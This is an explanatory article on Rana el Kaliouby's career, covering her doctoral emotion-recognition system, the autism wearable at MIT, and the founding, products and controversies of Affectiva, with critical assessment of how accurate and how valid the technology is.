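# Rana el Kaliouby: from emotion-reading software to Affectiva and venture investing

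## Who is Rana el Kaliouby, and what did she study in Cairo?

Rana el Kaliouby (born 1978) is an Egyptian-American computer scientist and entrepreneur who built software that estimates people's emotional and mental states from their faces. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the American University in Cairo (AUC) in 1998 and a master's in the same subject there in 2000. In 2001 she moved to the University of Cambridge, where she submitted her doctoral thesis in 2005. She then did research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 2009 she co-founded Affectiva with the MIT professor Rosalind Picard. She became its chief executive in 2016. The Swedish firm Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million, according to The Boston Globe, and kept her on for a time as deputy chief executive. She now invests in AI start-ups and hosts a podcast, *Pioneers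 of AI*.

### Two degrees in Cairo

El Kaliouby's parents both worked in computing. According to the opening chapter of her memoir, *Girl Decoded*, they met in a programming class her father taught, and her mother later worked as a programmer for a bank in Kuwait while raising three daughters. El Kaliouby entered the American University in Cairo (AUC) in 1993, aged 15. In a February 2020 talk there, she recalled having classes until about six in the evening and spending whole nights in the computer labs, according to the university's article *Rana el Kaliouby '98, 00* (El Gendy, 2020).

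AUC is a liberal arts university, so she also had to take courses such as Scientific Thinking and Philosophic Thinking, with electives in economics and psychology. At the time she thought this a "colossal waste of time". She has since changed her mind, and her later field was about half psychology. She minored in business administration and electronics, and received the President's Cup for finishing top of her class in 1998.

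She credits two professors, Amr El-Kadi and Amr Goneid, with steering her toward research. A third, Hoda Hosny, was the only woman on the computer science faculty, and el Kaliouby wanted more or less the same job. She told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (2020) that she had planned to graduate first in her class, get a master's and a doctorate abroad, then come back and teach. She did her master's at AUC instead. She taught there for a semester after Cambridge, and her first job had been in the university's Academic Computing Services, as AUC (2015) noted when she joined its board of trustees.

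Goneid supervised both her undergraduate and her graduate thesis projects. She said in *Ctrl + Feelings* (2010), a profile in AUC's magazine, that she spent her master's "building a computer that reads people's emotions through the face" and had a simple prototype by the end. The published record suggests a more modest project. In August 2001, Goneid and El Kaliouby (2001) presented a five-page conference paper, *Enhanced facial feature tracking of spontaneous and continuous expressions*, which very probably came out of this work. Feature tracking means following points on a face, such as the corners of the lips, from one video frame to the next, which a program has to do before it can guess at emotion. The focus on spontaneous and continuous expressions was still somewhat ambitious, because much of the research of the period used posed expressions in neatly cut clips.

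### Did Picard's book start it?

In the usual account, el Kaliouby came to study emotion because of one book, Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997). In the version she gave Ferriss, she had just graduated and was looking for a thesis topic when her fiancé found the book on Amazon. It took about three months to reach Cairo, including time in customs. After reading it, she took up the subject herself.

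Picard had come to that subject unwillingly. She was building mathematical models of how the brain detects patterns, and emotion seemed more relevant the more she learned. She told PBS, in *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?*, that as a woman she feared the subject would destroy her career, and she tried without success to recruit male researchers to take it on instead. One reviewer thought an early article of hers best suited to an in-flight magazine. She argued in the book that emotion plays a large part in human decision-making, so machines must have some emotional intelligence to understand what people need. Venkatraman (2020), reviewing the memoir for *Science*, points out that this ran strongly against the conventional view of pure logic as the highest form of AI.

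El Kaliouby gave a different account in the 2020 talk at AUC, where she traced her interest to her doctoral years. She was homesick, spent more time with her laptop than with any person, and realized that it could not detect how she felt. El Gendy calls this moment "the spark" and does not mention the book as an influence.

The dates count against this second story as an origin, because she was already working on faces when she arrived in Cambridge. Her paper with Goneid on tracking facial expressions dates from August 2001, and she left Cairo that September. There is early evidence for the book as an origin. In her doctoral thesis, *Mind-reading machines* (2005), she wrote that the research was "inspired by Rosalind W. Picard's vision and pioneering research". This was fifteen years before the memoir and four years before the two women had a company to promote.

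That is decent evidence, but el Kaliouby had reasons to be generous to Picard, who by 2005 had met her, offered her a post at MIT and commented on the dissertation. Her accounts of how she came across the book also differ slightly, though the differences matter little. It is a gift from her husband in the 2010 profile, her fiancé's find in the Ferriss interview, and something she "stumbled upon" in the PBS article. A larger problem is that the standard story leaves out Goneid's share in choosing the topic, although he supervised the work and put his name to the paper. Still, the evidence supports the role usually given to the book reasonably well.

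The homesickness probably came later and changed her purpose. On *Software that detects how you feel*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, el Kaliouby said that she first wanted to improve the way computers deal with people, and later came to see the problem as how people reach each other through computers. Hackford (2020), in *Reading Your Face*, an article for the Computer History Museum, also puts the book first, in Egypt, and the homesickness later, in England. There is some sign of this change in her publications too. In 2004 she and her Cambridge supervisor, Peter Robinson, published a paper on adding facial analysis to instant messaging, which is about what one would expect from someone who had typed messages home and found that nobody could tell she was unhappy.

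She chose Cambridge mostly for practical reasons. An academic career required a doctorate, and AUC's best students customarily went abroad for one. Her fiancé ran a company in Cairo, so the United States was too far away, but Britain was just about close enough. She applied to Cambridge and got in.

### The ideas she took with her

Picard defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". This definition covers far more than faces. El Kaliouby's thesis lists examples such as sensors that measure skin conductance or heart rate, a pressure-sensitive mouse, and programs that detect a user's frustration and respond to it. As an everyday illustration, she told Smithsonian Magazine that a smartphone has a record of who and where its owner is, but not of how the owner feels.

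She took the concept of theory of mind from psychology. It is the ability to attribute mental states to other people from their behavior and to use this to predict what they will do. She also calls it mind-reading. Psychologists divide it into a perceptual part and a reasoning part. A teacher uses the perceptual part when she sees a student's face and concludes that the student is confused. The standard test for the reasoning part involves false beliefs. If someone moves a man's keys while he is out of the room, an observer who saw this and has a working theory of mind expects him to look where he left them, because he does not know they were moved.

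El Kaliouby set out to automate only the perceptual part. In her thesis, she distinguishes a mental state (John is thinking) from its content (what John is thinking about) and says that people cannot observe either directly, but infer both with varying degrees of certainty. Ordinary software does not make these inferences, so a computer may wait forever for input from a user who has left the room. The University of Cambridge's project page, *Mind-reading machines*, cites Microsoft's retired paperclip assistant as a program that took the initiative but mostly annoyed people.

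Most earlier work on faces dealt with the basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. In 1971 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen reported that people in a number of cultures recognized these six from the face. On this theory each emotion is a built-in response to a threat or an opportunity, so that fear, for instance, leads to flight. The theory was already controversial when el Kaliouby wrote her thesis, and she gives the objections some room:

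- If universal recognition makes an emotion basic, the list may be too short, since some emotions are missing only because nobody has tested them. The Cambridge autism researcher Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues found that people in Japan, Spain and Britain all recognized guilt and scheming.
- The criterion itself may be wrong. The psychologist Nico Frijda and colleagues proposed readiness to act as the test, which gives a list with desire, interest, wonder and sorrow on it and without anger, fear or disgust.
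- Sorting emotions into six basic ones and a large remainder hides the differences among the remainder.

Her own reason for looking beyond the six basic emotions was more practical. People at a computer are seldom terrified or disgusted, and are much more often thinking, concentrating, unsure or interested. She called states like these "complex mental states", and her doctoral system dealt with them.

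She described facial movements using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It breaks them into 44 numbered action units. Pulling the corners of the lips outward and up, as in a smile, is action unit 12, and furrowing the brow is action unit 4. Two trained coders who disagree about what an expression means should still be able to agree on its numbers. Learning the system takes almost 100 hours, and coding one minute of video takes one to three hours, which is a strong argument for having a computer do the coding.

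FACS contains no emotion labels. Ekman and Friesen separately proposed that certain combinations of action units go with certain emotions, but classifying an expression is not the same as knowing what someone feels. A program can correctly detect action unit 12 in a face without having any evidence of what caused it. El Kaliouby knew this from the start, noting in her thesis that people smile from pride or simply to greet someone, and that happy people may show it in different ways or not at all. Laboratory studies made the problem look easier than it is because they used actors and assumed that a smile always meant happiness.

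She was still saying so in 2019, when she headed a company that sold such software. She told the program Should This Exist? that detecting the lip movement is the easier step and that turning it into a word for a feeling is "more tricky and more challenging". When asked about machines that might expose people's private thoughts, she said her software could register a nod or a smile, but "I have no idea what's going on in your head". Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who tests face-analysis systems for bias, went further on the same program and said it was contested whether anyone can measure an internal state from an outward expression.

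Caterina Fake, the program's host, also ran Affectiva's app on the 2017 BBC interview in which a small girl danced into her father's study while he was live on air. Fake thought he seemed to be grimacing as he gently pushed her back, but the app showed 100% joy, which she took to mean that he was delighted with his daughter. That was her inference, since the app had only classified his facial expression. He may have been delighted, but he was also an expert trying to finish a somber assessment of the Korean peninsula on live television, and people in that position smile for several reasons.

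### *Girl Decoded*

El Kaliouby wrote her memoir with Carol Colman, and the Currency imprint published it on April 21, 2020, while she was running Affectiva. It follows her from her childhood in Egypt and Kuwait through Cambridge, MIT and the company to her American citizenship. It covers both her science and the tension between a career and the expectations placed on what she calls a "nice Egyptian girl".

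Reviewers mostly liked *Girl Decoded*. Venkatraman found it "riveting" and praised its candor about the lonely stretches of el Kaliouby's training. Library Journal recommended it especially to readers interested in women in technology, and enjoyed the irony that she misread the people around her while teaching computers to read faces. Kirkus Reviews was more critical, calling the narrative "fairly one-sided" and optimistic. Its reviewer wanted more on technology addiction and on what happens when a company's interests conflict with the public's trust. The complaint about conflicting interests has some merit, since el Kaliouby was selling the technology she was writing about.

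El Kaliouby's degrees, prize, supervisor and first paper are all documented outside her memoir. For other details of her early career, the only source is her own account, in the memoir or in interviews she gave around its publication. For example, she describes her mother as "one of the first" female programmers in the Middle East in the book and "probably the first" in her conversation with Ferriss. Venkatraman also retells el Kaliouby's story of her first presentation at Cambridge, where a fellow student mentioned that his autistic brother had trouble with facial expressions and so sent her to Baron-Cohen. The thesis confirms that Baron-Cohen's group helped her and shared its recordings of acted expressions, but the memoir is the only source for the student and his brother.

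El Kaliouby's own thesis tabulates five influential systems for analyzing facial expressions that other researchers had published between 1995 and 1999, so claims about how new her idea was need particular care. Venkatraman writes that computers at the time could barely tell a human face from a piece of fruit, and in the talk that El Gendy reported, el Kaliouby described her Cambridge system as the "first-ever machine" to turn facial movements into codes and then into emotional inferences. In 2005 she made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that complex mental states had received almost no attention compared with the basic emotions.

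## What did her research at Cambridge and MIT build, and how well did it work?

El Kaliouby wrote her doctoral thesis at Newnham College, Cambridge, under Peter Robinson of the university's Computer Laboratory, and submitted it in March 2005. For the thesis, she built a program that takes live video of a face and estimates, about six times a second, the probability that the person is agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking or unsure. It ran in real time on a desktop PC. On acted expressions it did about as well as the best of the people she compared it with, but the thesis doesn't include a test on people who were actually confused or interested. At MIT, she and Picard set out to turn the program into a wearable aid for autistic people.

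### Learning from actors

Nobody had worked out which facial movements go with thinking or being unsure, so the program had to learn this from examples. El Kaliouby took them from the Mind Reading DVD, a guide to emotions that Baron-Cohen and colleagues had made to help autistic people recognize expressions. It covers 412 emotions and mental states in 24 groups, with six short clips of each, performed by 30 mostly British actors. The actors got a scenario but no instructions about facial expressions. A clip was kept if eight of ten judges agreed that it could show the intended state. This standard is fairly lenient, since a clip that could pass for "vigilant" might also pass for "unsure".

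Besides using Baron-Cohen's clips, she adapted her six classes from his groups. In her acknowledgments, she credits him with inspiring many of the ideas in the thesis.

To find out what the program would need, she first ran two experiments with human viewers. In the first, she cut 24 clips into segments of about a second and showed them to eight people, who chose among four words for each. They got 71% right for basic emotions but only 51.5% for complex mental states, where guessing would give 25%. No particular segment revealed a complex state. A viewer limited to the six basic emotions would almost certainly label one smile in the thesis as happiness, though it comes from a clip labeled "comprehending". In the second experiment, people saw consecutive segments together, which helped them a good deal with complex states but hardly at all with basic emotions. Most of the improvement came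 from seeing about two seconds of preceding video.

Eight viewers is a very small sample, and she treated the first result as preliminary. Still, the two experiments explain why she designed her program to combine many weak cues, including head movements, over a couple of seconds. Most earlier systems instead matched one expression to one emotion.

### From video to a nod

The program works in stages, each covering a longer stretch of time than the last. First, commercial tracking software finds the face and follows points on it, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes and mouth.

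The next stage turns the movement of these points into actions, each lasting five frames, or a sixth of a second. The actions correspond to numbered units in FACS, the coding scheme for facial movements. Most of the rules are simple geometry. For example, if one eye looks wider than the other, the program infers that the head has turned. In el Kaliouby and Robinson's 2004 version, the program measures the distance from each corner of the mouth to a point at the middle of the resting mouth. It counts an average increase of 10% or more as pulling the lips, as in a smile, and a decrease of 10% or more as a pucker. Color helps the program distinguish teeth from the dark opening of the mouth.

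The third stage takes six consecutive actions, or about a second of video, and checks them for nine "displays": a nod, a shake, a tilt or a turn of the head, a lip pull, a pucker, an open mouth, visible teeth and raised eyebrows. She trained a hidden Markov model for each display. Such a model describes a process that moves step by step between states nobody can observe directly. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces observable symbols with certain probabilities. Once the probabilities are set, one can calculate how likely the model is to produce any given sequence of symbols.

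Her model of a nod has two hidden states, which correspond roughly to the head going down and the head coming up, and three symbols: up, down and neither. After training on 37 examples, the model had a 0.86 probability of switching from the first state to the second and a 0.83 probability of switching back. A sequence like up, down, up, down therefore gets a high probability and counts as a nod, while a head that goes up and stays there gets a low one. A model of this kind can recognize nods at different speeds and nods that start in either direction.

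This part worked well, detecting an average of 96.5% of the displays in clips from the DVD, with a false positive rate of 7.1%. The program missed some slow or slight nods and sometimes mistook reflected light for teeth.

### From a nod to a state of mind

The last stage uses dynamic Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows show how one event changes the probability of another. A dynamic one repeats the diagram for each moment in time and adds arrows from one moment to the next. El Kaliouby made a separate network for each of the six classes. In the network for "unsure", a hidden yes-or-no event represents whether the person is unsure. Arrows run from this event to several displays, and another arrow runs to it from the same event a moment earlier, because someone who was unsure a moment ago probably still is.

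Training gives the network the probability of each display when a person is unsure and when the person is not. Bayes' rule then lets the program reason backward from the displays to the state. Leaving out the link with the previous moment, the calculation is:

P(unsure | displays) ∝ P(unsure) × P(head shake | unsure) × P(lip pucker | unsure) × …

The multiplication assumes that the displays are independent once the mental state is fixed, so that an agreeing person who nods is no more likely to smile than one who does not. This is surely false of real faces, but classifiers that make the assumption often work well. In the trained networks, a head shake raises the probability of "disagreeing" and, to a smaller extent, "unsure", and lowers the probability of "concentrating" and "thinking". Since there are six separate networks, the program can find that someone is both thinking and unsure.

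One of her worked examples is a six-second clip of an actor playing "undecided", which belongs to the "unsure" class. The program detects a head shake, a tilt, a turn, a pucker and raised eyebrows, and recalculates the probability of each of the six classes as these movements appear and disappear. She defines each class's error as one minus its average probability over the clip. The error is 0.11 for "unsure", 0.52 for "thinking", 0.61 for "interested" and at least 0.90 for the other three. The program chooses the class with the lowest error, so it correctly labels the clip "unsure".

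An early mistake can distort the program's later estimates. In one clip, a woman acts "vigilant", which should count as "concentrating". Three seconds in, she shifts her body sideways. The program mistakes this for a head shake, the probability of "concentrating" falls to zero, and the program labels the clip "unsure".

### How accurate was it?

El Kaliouby ran two main tests. For the first, she chose 174 clips from the DVD, covering 29 shades of the six classes, and dropped ten because the tracker could not find the face. She then trained the program 164 times, each time leaving out one clip and testing the program on it.

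The second test was harder. In July 2004, while demonstrating the program at a computer vision conference in Washington, she asked 16 people there to act the six states for her camera. Each person named the state before acting it, and she used that as the label. People walked around in the background, she used the room's existing lighting, and a few volunteers talked or looked down. The program, trained only on the DVD, could process 88 of the 96 clips. Some months later, 18 employees of a company, mostly software developers, classified the same 88 clips.

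| Class | Program, DVD clips | Program, conference clips | 18 people, conference clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 76.5% | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| Concentrating | 88.9% | 73.3% | 46.8% |
| Disagreeing | 81.0% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Interested | 76.7% | 53.8% | 49.0% |
| Thinking | 64.5% | 26.7% | 40.1% |
| Unsure | 76.7% | 60.0% | 45.1% |
| Mean of the classes | 77.4% | 63.5% | 54.5% |

The program clearly did better than picking a class at random, which would give 16.7%. The scoring was slightly generous, because the program could give a clip more than one label and got credit if any was right. This affected only seven of the 125 correct answers in the first test, and without them accuracy would fall from 76% to 72%.

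The most impressive result in the thesis is that the program did about as well as the best human judge, but the comparison favored the program. The average judge got 53.0% of the clips right (the 54.5% in the table averages over classes instead), and the best got 63.6%, almost exactly the program's score. The program had trained on well over a hundred labeled examples of the same classes, while the judges had seen none. Michael Lyons, a researcher on facial expression, made the same objection when a neural network seemed to outperform people on his own set of face images. Also, a judge's answer counted as right only if it matched what the volunteer had meant to act, and for some clips no judge's answer did. That probably reflects the acting of the volunteers, who were computer scientists, more than anyone's ability to read faces. At least 85% of the judges agreed on a label for only about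 one clip in nine. The program got 80% of those clips right, but there were only about ten of them.

The program did worst on "thinking" in both tests, and on the conference clips it recognized only four of 15 examples. This was the only class where people did better than the program. Volunteers often showed thinking by looking away or scratching their chins, but the program did not consider gaze or hands.

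In about half of the first test's cases, the actor in the test clip also appeared in the training clips for the same class, playing a different shade of it. For example, the program may have trained on a man looking puzzled and then been tested on the same man looking baffled. El Kaliouby points out that this is still harder than recognizing the same smile twice, but it makes 77.4% a somewhat optimistic estimate of how well the program would do with strangers. The second test avoids this problem.

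Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of clips. The program had reached 89.5% on an earlier set of 106 videos, which had fewer shades in each class and more similar expressions. (The 2004 paper with Robinson gives 87.4% for what looks like the same set, with 117 videos in its text and 106 in its table.) The clips explain most of the difference from the later result, so anyone quoting a figure near 90% should mention that it comes from the easier test.

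The most serious limit is that both tests used only posed expressions. These usually differ from natural ones in appearance and timing, and el Kaliouby listed collecting natural expressions as future work. Her results are good evidence that a program can tell which of six states someone is acting, but much weaker evidence that it can tell when a computer user is confused.

### The emotional hearing aid and the work at MIT

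El Kaliouby's plan to help autistic people began in Cambridge, where she and Robinson (2003) proposed an "emotional hearing aid" for people with Asperger syndrome. By 2004 they were building a prototype. *The emotional hearing aid* (el Kaliouby and Robinson, 2005) describes a portable device to help children read other people's expressions and respond to them. Wikipedia mistakenly places the device at MIT, an understandable error because the MIT project continued the same idea. According to TechNewsWorld, work on a wearable system had been under way since 2004, and el Kaliouby was building its first prototype at the MIT Media Lab.

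She was at the MIT Media Lab by 2006. MIT Technology Review's *Help for Autism* (2006) describes her as a postdoctoral associate in November of that year, and the staff list for the lab's course *Autism Theory and Technology* also has her as a postdoc. Conference abstracts by Teeters, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2008) and Eckhardt, Madsen and colleagues (2009) still list the lab as her affiliation but don't give a job title. The second abstract is from May 2009, so she was there until at least the year she co-founded Affectiva.

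The MIT device was called the emotional-social intelligence prosthesis, or ESP. In December 2006, The New York Times Magazine described a version in which a small camera on a cap or glasses films the other person in a conversation, and a hand-held computer analyzes the face with software like that of the thesis (quoted in MindBlog's *A "mind reading" prosthesis for autistic people*, 2006). The wearer could learn, for instance, that the listener had lost interest.

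The reasoning behind it came partly from Baron-Cohen, now a co-author, who holds that many autistic people have difficulty with empathy but are good at "systemizing", working out the rules by which something operates. El Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen (2006), in *Affective Computing and Autism*, quote an autistic person who lies awake going over conversations to find out what went wrong. A device that labelled expressions as they happened might do some of this analysis during the conversation, when it could still help.

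The team soon found that an autistic wearer may not look at the other person's face, which leaves the camera filming the floor or a shirt pocket. Filming people without their consent was also a problem. Alea Teeters, a graduate student in the group, dealt with both problems by turning the camera around. Her Self-Cam sits on the chest and points up at the wearer's own face. This changed what the device was for, since a single Self-Cam provides no information about anyone else. Two people who both wore one could exchange the results. The wearer could also study recordings of his own expressions, knowing what he had felt at the time, and perhaps become more interested in other people's.

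El Kaliouby and colleagues planned to test this with the Groden Center, an autism school in Providence, Rhode Island. Young adults with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism would each wear a Self-Cam while talking to a teacher who also wore one, so that nobody felt singled out. Afterward they would review the video in slow motion, and parents or teachers would help them name the expressions. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a National Science Foundation award for the joint project.

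In 2006 all of this was still a plan, so the press coverage that autumn came before any evidence that the device helped. A graduate thesis that el Kaliouby co-supervised describes the project's later trial, with 20 autistic participants, of a related toolkit for recording conversations and labeling the expressions in them.

The 2006 paper describes two risks of such a device. If people know that someone is wearing one, they may expect quicker and better responses from him, and it could become "more burdensome than helpful". Information about people's feelings might also help others to manipulate them. The three authors asked whether autistic people needed technological "fixes" at all, and said they would rather build tools that people could choose to use to develop their own abilities.

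### Was it mind reading?

El Kaliouby's thesis is called *Mind-reading machines*, though she rules out telepathy in the first paragraph of the introduction. Journalists picked up the title. ITBusiness.ca reported that MIT researchers had developed "a mind-reading machine", then acknowledged in the next sentence that it did not reveal anyone's innermost thoughts.

Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, looked back on the thesis and on the coverage of the ESP. He was impressed by her "ambitious attempt" to model how people perceive expressions, which he thought more meaningful than the usual sorting of face images into categories. He also defends her against the charge of claiming telepathy. (He counts Baron-Cohen among her thesis advisors, but she names only Robinson as her supervisor.)

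He thought the term "mind reading" was bound to mislead the public, and that "a computational model of the theory of mind" would have been accurate and less sensational. He also doubted that such systems could work outside rather constrained situations, because the meaning of an expression depends so much on context.

Lyons had a reason to distance himself from anything called mind reading, because he was defending his own face images against critics who had accused him of claiming to read people's inner states from them. But he had raised these doubts in talks in 2007 and 2008, before Affectiva existed. He is right about the name, since few people who see a headline will read the definition in a thesis. El Kaliouby largely agreed with him about context. She had found that a smile can mean comprehension, and she listed the time, the place and the task among the things a better system would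 have to take into account. Lyons ends by wondering whether the outcome would have been "more benign" if she had continued the research as science and not as a business.

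## How did she build and lead Affectiva?

El Kaliouby and Picard founded Affectiva in April 2009 and developed two products, a wristband that measured emotional arousal through the skin and software that analyzed faces. Four years later the company dropped the wristband, Picard left, and the face software was mostly a tool for advertisers. El Kaliouby wasn't running the company then. She became chief executive in 2016 and brought the software to cars.

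### Leaving the lab

While the two women were working on the autism project at MIT, large companies kept asking whether the software could do something for them. They suggested cars, banks, shops and product tests, and el Kaliouby kept a log. When it reached 20 uses, she and Picard decided to start a company, she told Should This Exist? The lab's director encouraged them, according to Hackford. (Hackford dates the founding to 2010, but the biography attached to a Microsoft talk by Picard, *Emotion Technology*, gives April 2009.)

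Picard was interested in customers as well as health, so it is only partly right to describe Affectiva as a health project that advertisers took over. The summary of her Microsoft talk starts with autism and moves on to customer experience. Her World Science Festival biography, written while she was Affectiva's chairman and chief scientist, lists marketing and advertising among the applications of her work.

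The wristband, called the Q Sensor, measured the electrical properties of the skin, which change with excitement or stress. It cost $2,000. Hospitals, universities and the marketing group Interpublic tried it before the launch, according to Research Live's *Affectiva launches emotional measurement wristband*. Picard's team discovered its most promising medical use by accident. They had put wristbands on autistic children to study their emotions, and found that changes in the skin signal could predict epileptic seizures.

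By May 2011 Affectiva had won a grant to develop an online version of Affdex, its face software, so that people could watch an advertisement in front of their own webcams, according to Daily Research News' *Affectiva Keeps Watch on Consumer Emotions* (2011). The founders at first avoided the word "emotion" because they feared it would go over badly in a mostly male industry, according to Roland Berger's *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology*. Market research was what attracted investors. Procter & Gamble, an early partner, took the software into 19 countries. Every test brought in revenue and more faces to learn from, and a school for autistic students could not offer anything comparable.

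### Picard's departure

Affectiva stopped taking orders for the Q Sensor on April 30, 2013, citing "strong and growing market demand" for Affdex. Comstock couldn't reach Picard, who was on sabbatical, but noticed that the company's team page no longer listed her and concluded in *Mobile epilepsy sensors* that she had apparently split with it. Roland Berger and Hackford also date her departure to 2013.

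Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of el Kaliouby in The New Yorker, *We Know How You Feel* (January 2015), gives Picard's side. Picard thought the company had come to care only about the face and advertising, and had left its original mission behind. The timing fits, since the product Affectiva dropped was based on a device that she and her student Ming-Zher Poh had developed. Her next move also fits, since she co-founded Empatica, a health company that works on wearable sensors, and became its chief scientist.

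None of this shows that el Kaliouby pushed Picard out or decided to drop the sensor. David Berman was chief executive in August 2012, according to Daily Research News' *Partners Combine Emotion and Eye Tracking* (2012), and Nick Langeveld had the job by July 2014, according to Affectiva (2014). Hackford describes el Kaliouby as chief executive at the time of the split, which is about three years too early. El Kaliouby did stay, though, and later defended the business Picard had objected to.

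### From a webcam to an emotion score

In *AFFDEX 2.0*, Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2022) give the fullest description of how Affdex works and compare their version with one from 2016. They were engineers at Smart Eye, which had bought Affectiva the year before.

The program first finds a face in the video and locates four points on it: the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin. It uses these to estimate which way the head is facing. It then aligns the image of the face, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to two neural networks, which score 20 facial movements. Nineteen are action units from FACS, and the other is the smirk.

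The networks learned from about 41,000 videos in which trained coders had marked the movements. The engineers tested the networks on another 8,200. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.88, up from 0.84 for the older version. The networks scored highest on smiles, at 0.97, and lowest on dropped jaws, at 0.71.

The last step turns movements into emotions, and it is surprisingly simple. Each of seven emotions (the basic six and contempt) is a weighted sum of the movement scores. For anger it looks roughly like this, with positive weights *a* to *e*:

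anger = *a* × brow furrow + *b* × lip corners down + *c* × lips pressed − *d* × brow raise − *e* × smile

The engineers based the weights on a guide by Friesen, Ekman and colleagues that matches action units to emotions. They added the negative terms to reduce false alarms. If the program detects none of the seven emotions, it labels the face neutral.

El Kaliouby's thesis program used mostly hand-written rules to find facial movements and learned their meanings from actors. Affdex learned to find movements from ordinary people watching advertisements, while its engineers fixed the meanings in advance. Its formula for anger also ignores what the face did a moment earlier, which the thesis program took into account. Affdex is therefore much better at finding movements on natural faces in bad light, but there is less reason to trust the emotions it infers from them. Bishay and colleagues test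 the movement scores thoroughly but report no test of the seven emotion scores.

The engineers did test two new states, sentimentality and confusion. For confusion, they compared viewers of 19 confusing advertisements with viewers of 21 clear ones and found six combinations of movements associated with the confusing ones. A score based on these combinations separated the two kinds of advertisement well (0.86, compared with 0.53 for a furrowed brow alone). Advertisers can use that result, but the confusion label applies to the advertisement, so it doesn't establish that any particular viewer was confused. The engineers also don't mention checking the six combinations on a separate set of advertisements.

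Confusion is close to "unsure", one of the six states in the thesis. In The Brainfluence Podcast's *Girl Decoded with Rana el Kaliouby* (2020), she called the six basic emotions a very simplistic view and said that Affectiva had gone beyond them. When Caterina Fake used Affectiva's iPhone app for her 2019 program, it reported exactly those six emotions.

### Nine million faces

Affectiva recruited people online to watch advertisements and recorded them through their webcams. El Kaliouby says participants always knew the camera was on and could refuse. The company claimed to have collected more than 4 million faces from 75 countries by May 2016, and el Kaliouby claimed over 9 million responses from 90 countries in April 2020. The training data was much smaller than these totals. Labeling by hand is slow, and only about 55,000 videos had the expert labels that the 2022 version needed.

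Despite its large data collection, Affectiva's software worked less well for some groups. El Kaliouby told Fake that important clients in China had once called it "rubbish". Its training data had included few examples of the slight, polite smile common in parts of Asia, and she said adding more solved the problem. Other gaps lasted longer. In the 2016 version, face tracking worked 92.4% of the time for white participants and 85.6% for those of African ethnicity. The 2022 version nearly closed this gap, at 96.1% and 94.2%. For people over 65, the score for detecting facial movements rose only from 0.65 to 0.71, while it was about 0.88 for those aged 18 to 24 in both versions.

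The customer figures also come from the company, which claimed 1,400 brands as customers in 2016 and later a quarter of the Fortune Global 500, including Mars, Kellogg's and CBS. Neither figure measures how much those customers spent.

### Chief executive

On May 25, 2016, Affectiva (2016) announced that el Kaliouby would become chief executive and Langeveld chairman. It also announced $14 million in new funding, led by Fenox Venture Capital, on top of $20 million raised earlier. The earlier money included a $12 million round in 2012, according to Huang's *Advancing “Emotion A.I.” for Ads and Gaming*. Investors in that round included WPP, an advertising group with a direct interest in testing advertisements.

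Roland Berger puts Affectiva's total funding at $50 million by April 2019. Affectiva announced another $26 million that month, but its rounds then add up to about $60 million, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

When she took over, Affectiva's business was mainly in advertising, marketing and gaming. In March 2018 the company launched a system that used cameras inside a car to monitor drivers and passengers, and it worked with carmakers including BMW, Porsche and Hyundai. Driver monitoring suits this technology because closed eyes are among the movements Affdex detects best, and a driver whose eyes keep closing is probably sleepy, regardless of his emotions. El Kaliouby also found more agreement on this use than on others. She told Fake that countries with very different views on privacy accepted the case for sensors in cars, and that China was pushing for rules on them.

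### The money she turned down

El Kaliouby often says that in 2011, Affectiva was a couple of months from shutting down when the venture arm of an intelligence agency offered it about $40 million, mainly for surveillance and lie detection. She and Picard had agreed at Picard's kitchen table to stay out of security work, and the company refused.

An outside report, Associated Press' *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?* (2018), opens with a CIA-backed fund whose money el Kaliouby and her colleagues turned down, but the reporter quotes only her on the matter. The full text, on Truthdig, includes no comment from the fund and gives neither its name nor the sum. It seems likely that the fund approached them. The $40 million is harder to accept on her word alone, because it is more than Affectiva had raised from all its investors by 2016.

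The policy is better documented than the offer. Wamda (2016) reported that Affectiva would not go into lie detection, and in 2018 el Kaliouby ruled out "any security, airport, even lie detection stuff". Her other main rule was consent, and she told Fake that the license forbade customers to use the software on people who had not agreed to it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Wouldn’t You Like Alexa Better if It Knew When It Was Annoying*, she also gave consent as her reason for avoiding security work. She added that the company had no plans to make tools for pornography or sex robots, though she expected a big market there.

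These were real limits, and she believed they cost the company a clear path to large profits. But on the Brainfluence podcast she defended companies that have job applicants record video answers for an algorithm to score, partly on nonverbal cues. She argued that human interviewers are biased, while the algorithm is blind to gender, ethnicity and age, and a person still watches the videos. However, an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse, so their agreement may mean very little, and the reviewer may never get to the lowest-ranked videos. Hiding someone's age from a program also doesn't make it equally accurate for everyone, as Affdex's own results for people over 65 show.

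### Do faces show emotion?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published the most important scientific objection in 2019, in a review called *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people who feel a basic emotion usually make the expected face, and whether people who make that face usually feel the emotion. They concluded that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that angry people do something else much of the time, and people also scowl when they are not angry. The patterns vary with culture and situation, and between people in the same situation. They therefore thought that software could detect a scowl but could not infer anger from the scowl alone.

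This applies to the weighted sum in Affdex. El Kaliouby said on the Brainfluence podcast that a furrowed brow can look angry or confused. Fake ran the app on the host of Miss Universe 2015, who had just realized that he had crowned the wrong woman. The app's disgust score jumped to 80% as he looked down at his card. Embarrassment or dread seems more likely, but the app had no category for either.

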